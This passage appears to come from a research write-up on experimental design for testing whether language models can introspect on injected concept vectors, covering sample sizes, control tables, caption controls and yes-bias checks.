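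The sample has to come from different concepts, vectors and wordings, because repeating one prompt adds almost no information. With nine concepts, as in the Qwen experiments, and a standard deviation of 1.0 in $T$ between concepts, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.8 either side of the mean, so a null result would not rule out a modest effect. Testing more concepts would be feasible, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues needed only about 75 GPU-hours for nine concepts, ten vectors per concept and 24 prompts, and that figure includes a separate analysis.

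### Controls for the rest of the table

The crossed design keeps the table's length and format nearly constant, so it doesn't show their effect on the answer. To measure that effect, the experimenter needs a neutral table with the same number of tokens and the same layout, but with "red" and "blue" in place of "yes" and "no". A comparison with a prompt that has no table would show the combined effect of the length, the numbers and the layout.

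The words "yes" and "no" need a different control, because the table both mentions them and shows which is ahead. To separate these effects, a mirrored table swaps the two words everywhere and leaves the numbers in place. Suppose the original table raises the log-odds by 1.0 compared with the neutral one, and the mirrored table raises them by 0.6. If the two effects add, mentioning the words contributes the average of the two shifts, 0.8, and having "yes" ahead contributes half their difference, 0.2.

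Changing the caption from "your layers" to "another model's layers" tests whether attributing the readout to the model itself affects its answer. An equal shift under both captions would suggest that the attribution makes no difference. A smaller shift under the second caption would be harder to interpret, because a model might respond to a caption without being able to check it, as Llama and Gemma seem to have done with Konrad's labels. Giving the whole conversation to an outside model, as in the cross-model neurofeedback design, is therefore a useful second test.

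An experiment can also vary the question. Lederman and Mahowald use a control that keeps the format of the injection question but asks whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. If showing the model a table about its own layers raises the probability of "yes" as much on this control as on the injection question, the table has probably made the model more willing to agree with strange claims.

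Ordinary questions are a broader check for the yes-bias that *Introspection or entropy?* found with injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide 34 suitable questions, which they used to test whether their injections affected unrelated answers. With the accurate description of the injection, the results were:

| Type of question | Example | Largest shift in P(yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly no (16) | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | under 0.2 points |
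| Plainly yes (8) | Is the Earth a planet? | under 0.2 points |
| No clear answer (6) | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 points |
| No, but often misjudged (4) | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 points |
| Injected thought | Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message? | 39.1 points |

These figures are in percentage points, so we can't tell from them how specific the injection's effect was. Under several prompts, answers to the often-misjudged questions shifted more than answers to the introspection question. A table trial should use control questions whose starting log-odds match the main question's.

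The experimenter could also make tables from the ordinary questions. Suppose the model answers "no" when asked whether snakes have eyelids, but the readout at a middle layer ranks "yes" above "no". The experimenter could paste in that readout and ask again, to test whether the model can use a table when the question isn't about its inner workings. If the model has learned to deny introspection, that shouldn't interfere here. If true tables shifted these answers more than swapped ones did, but made no such difference to the question about injected thoughts, an inability to read lens tables would be a poor explanation for the failure.
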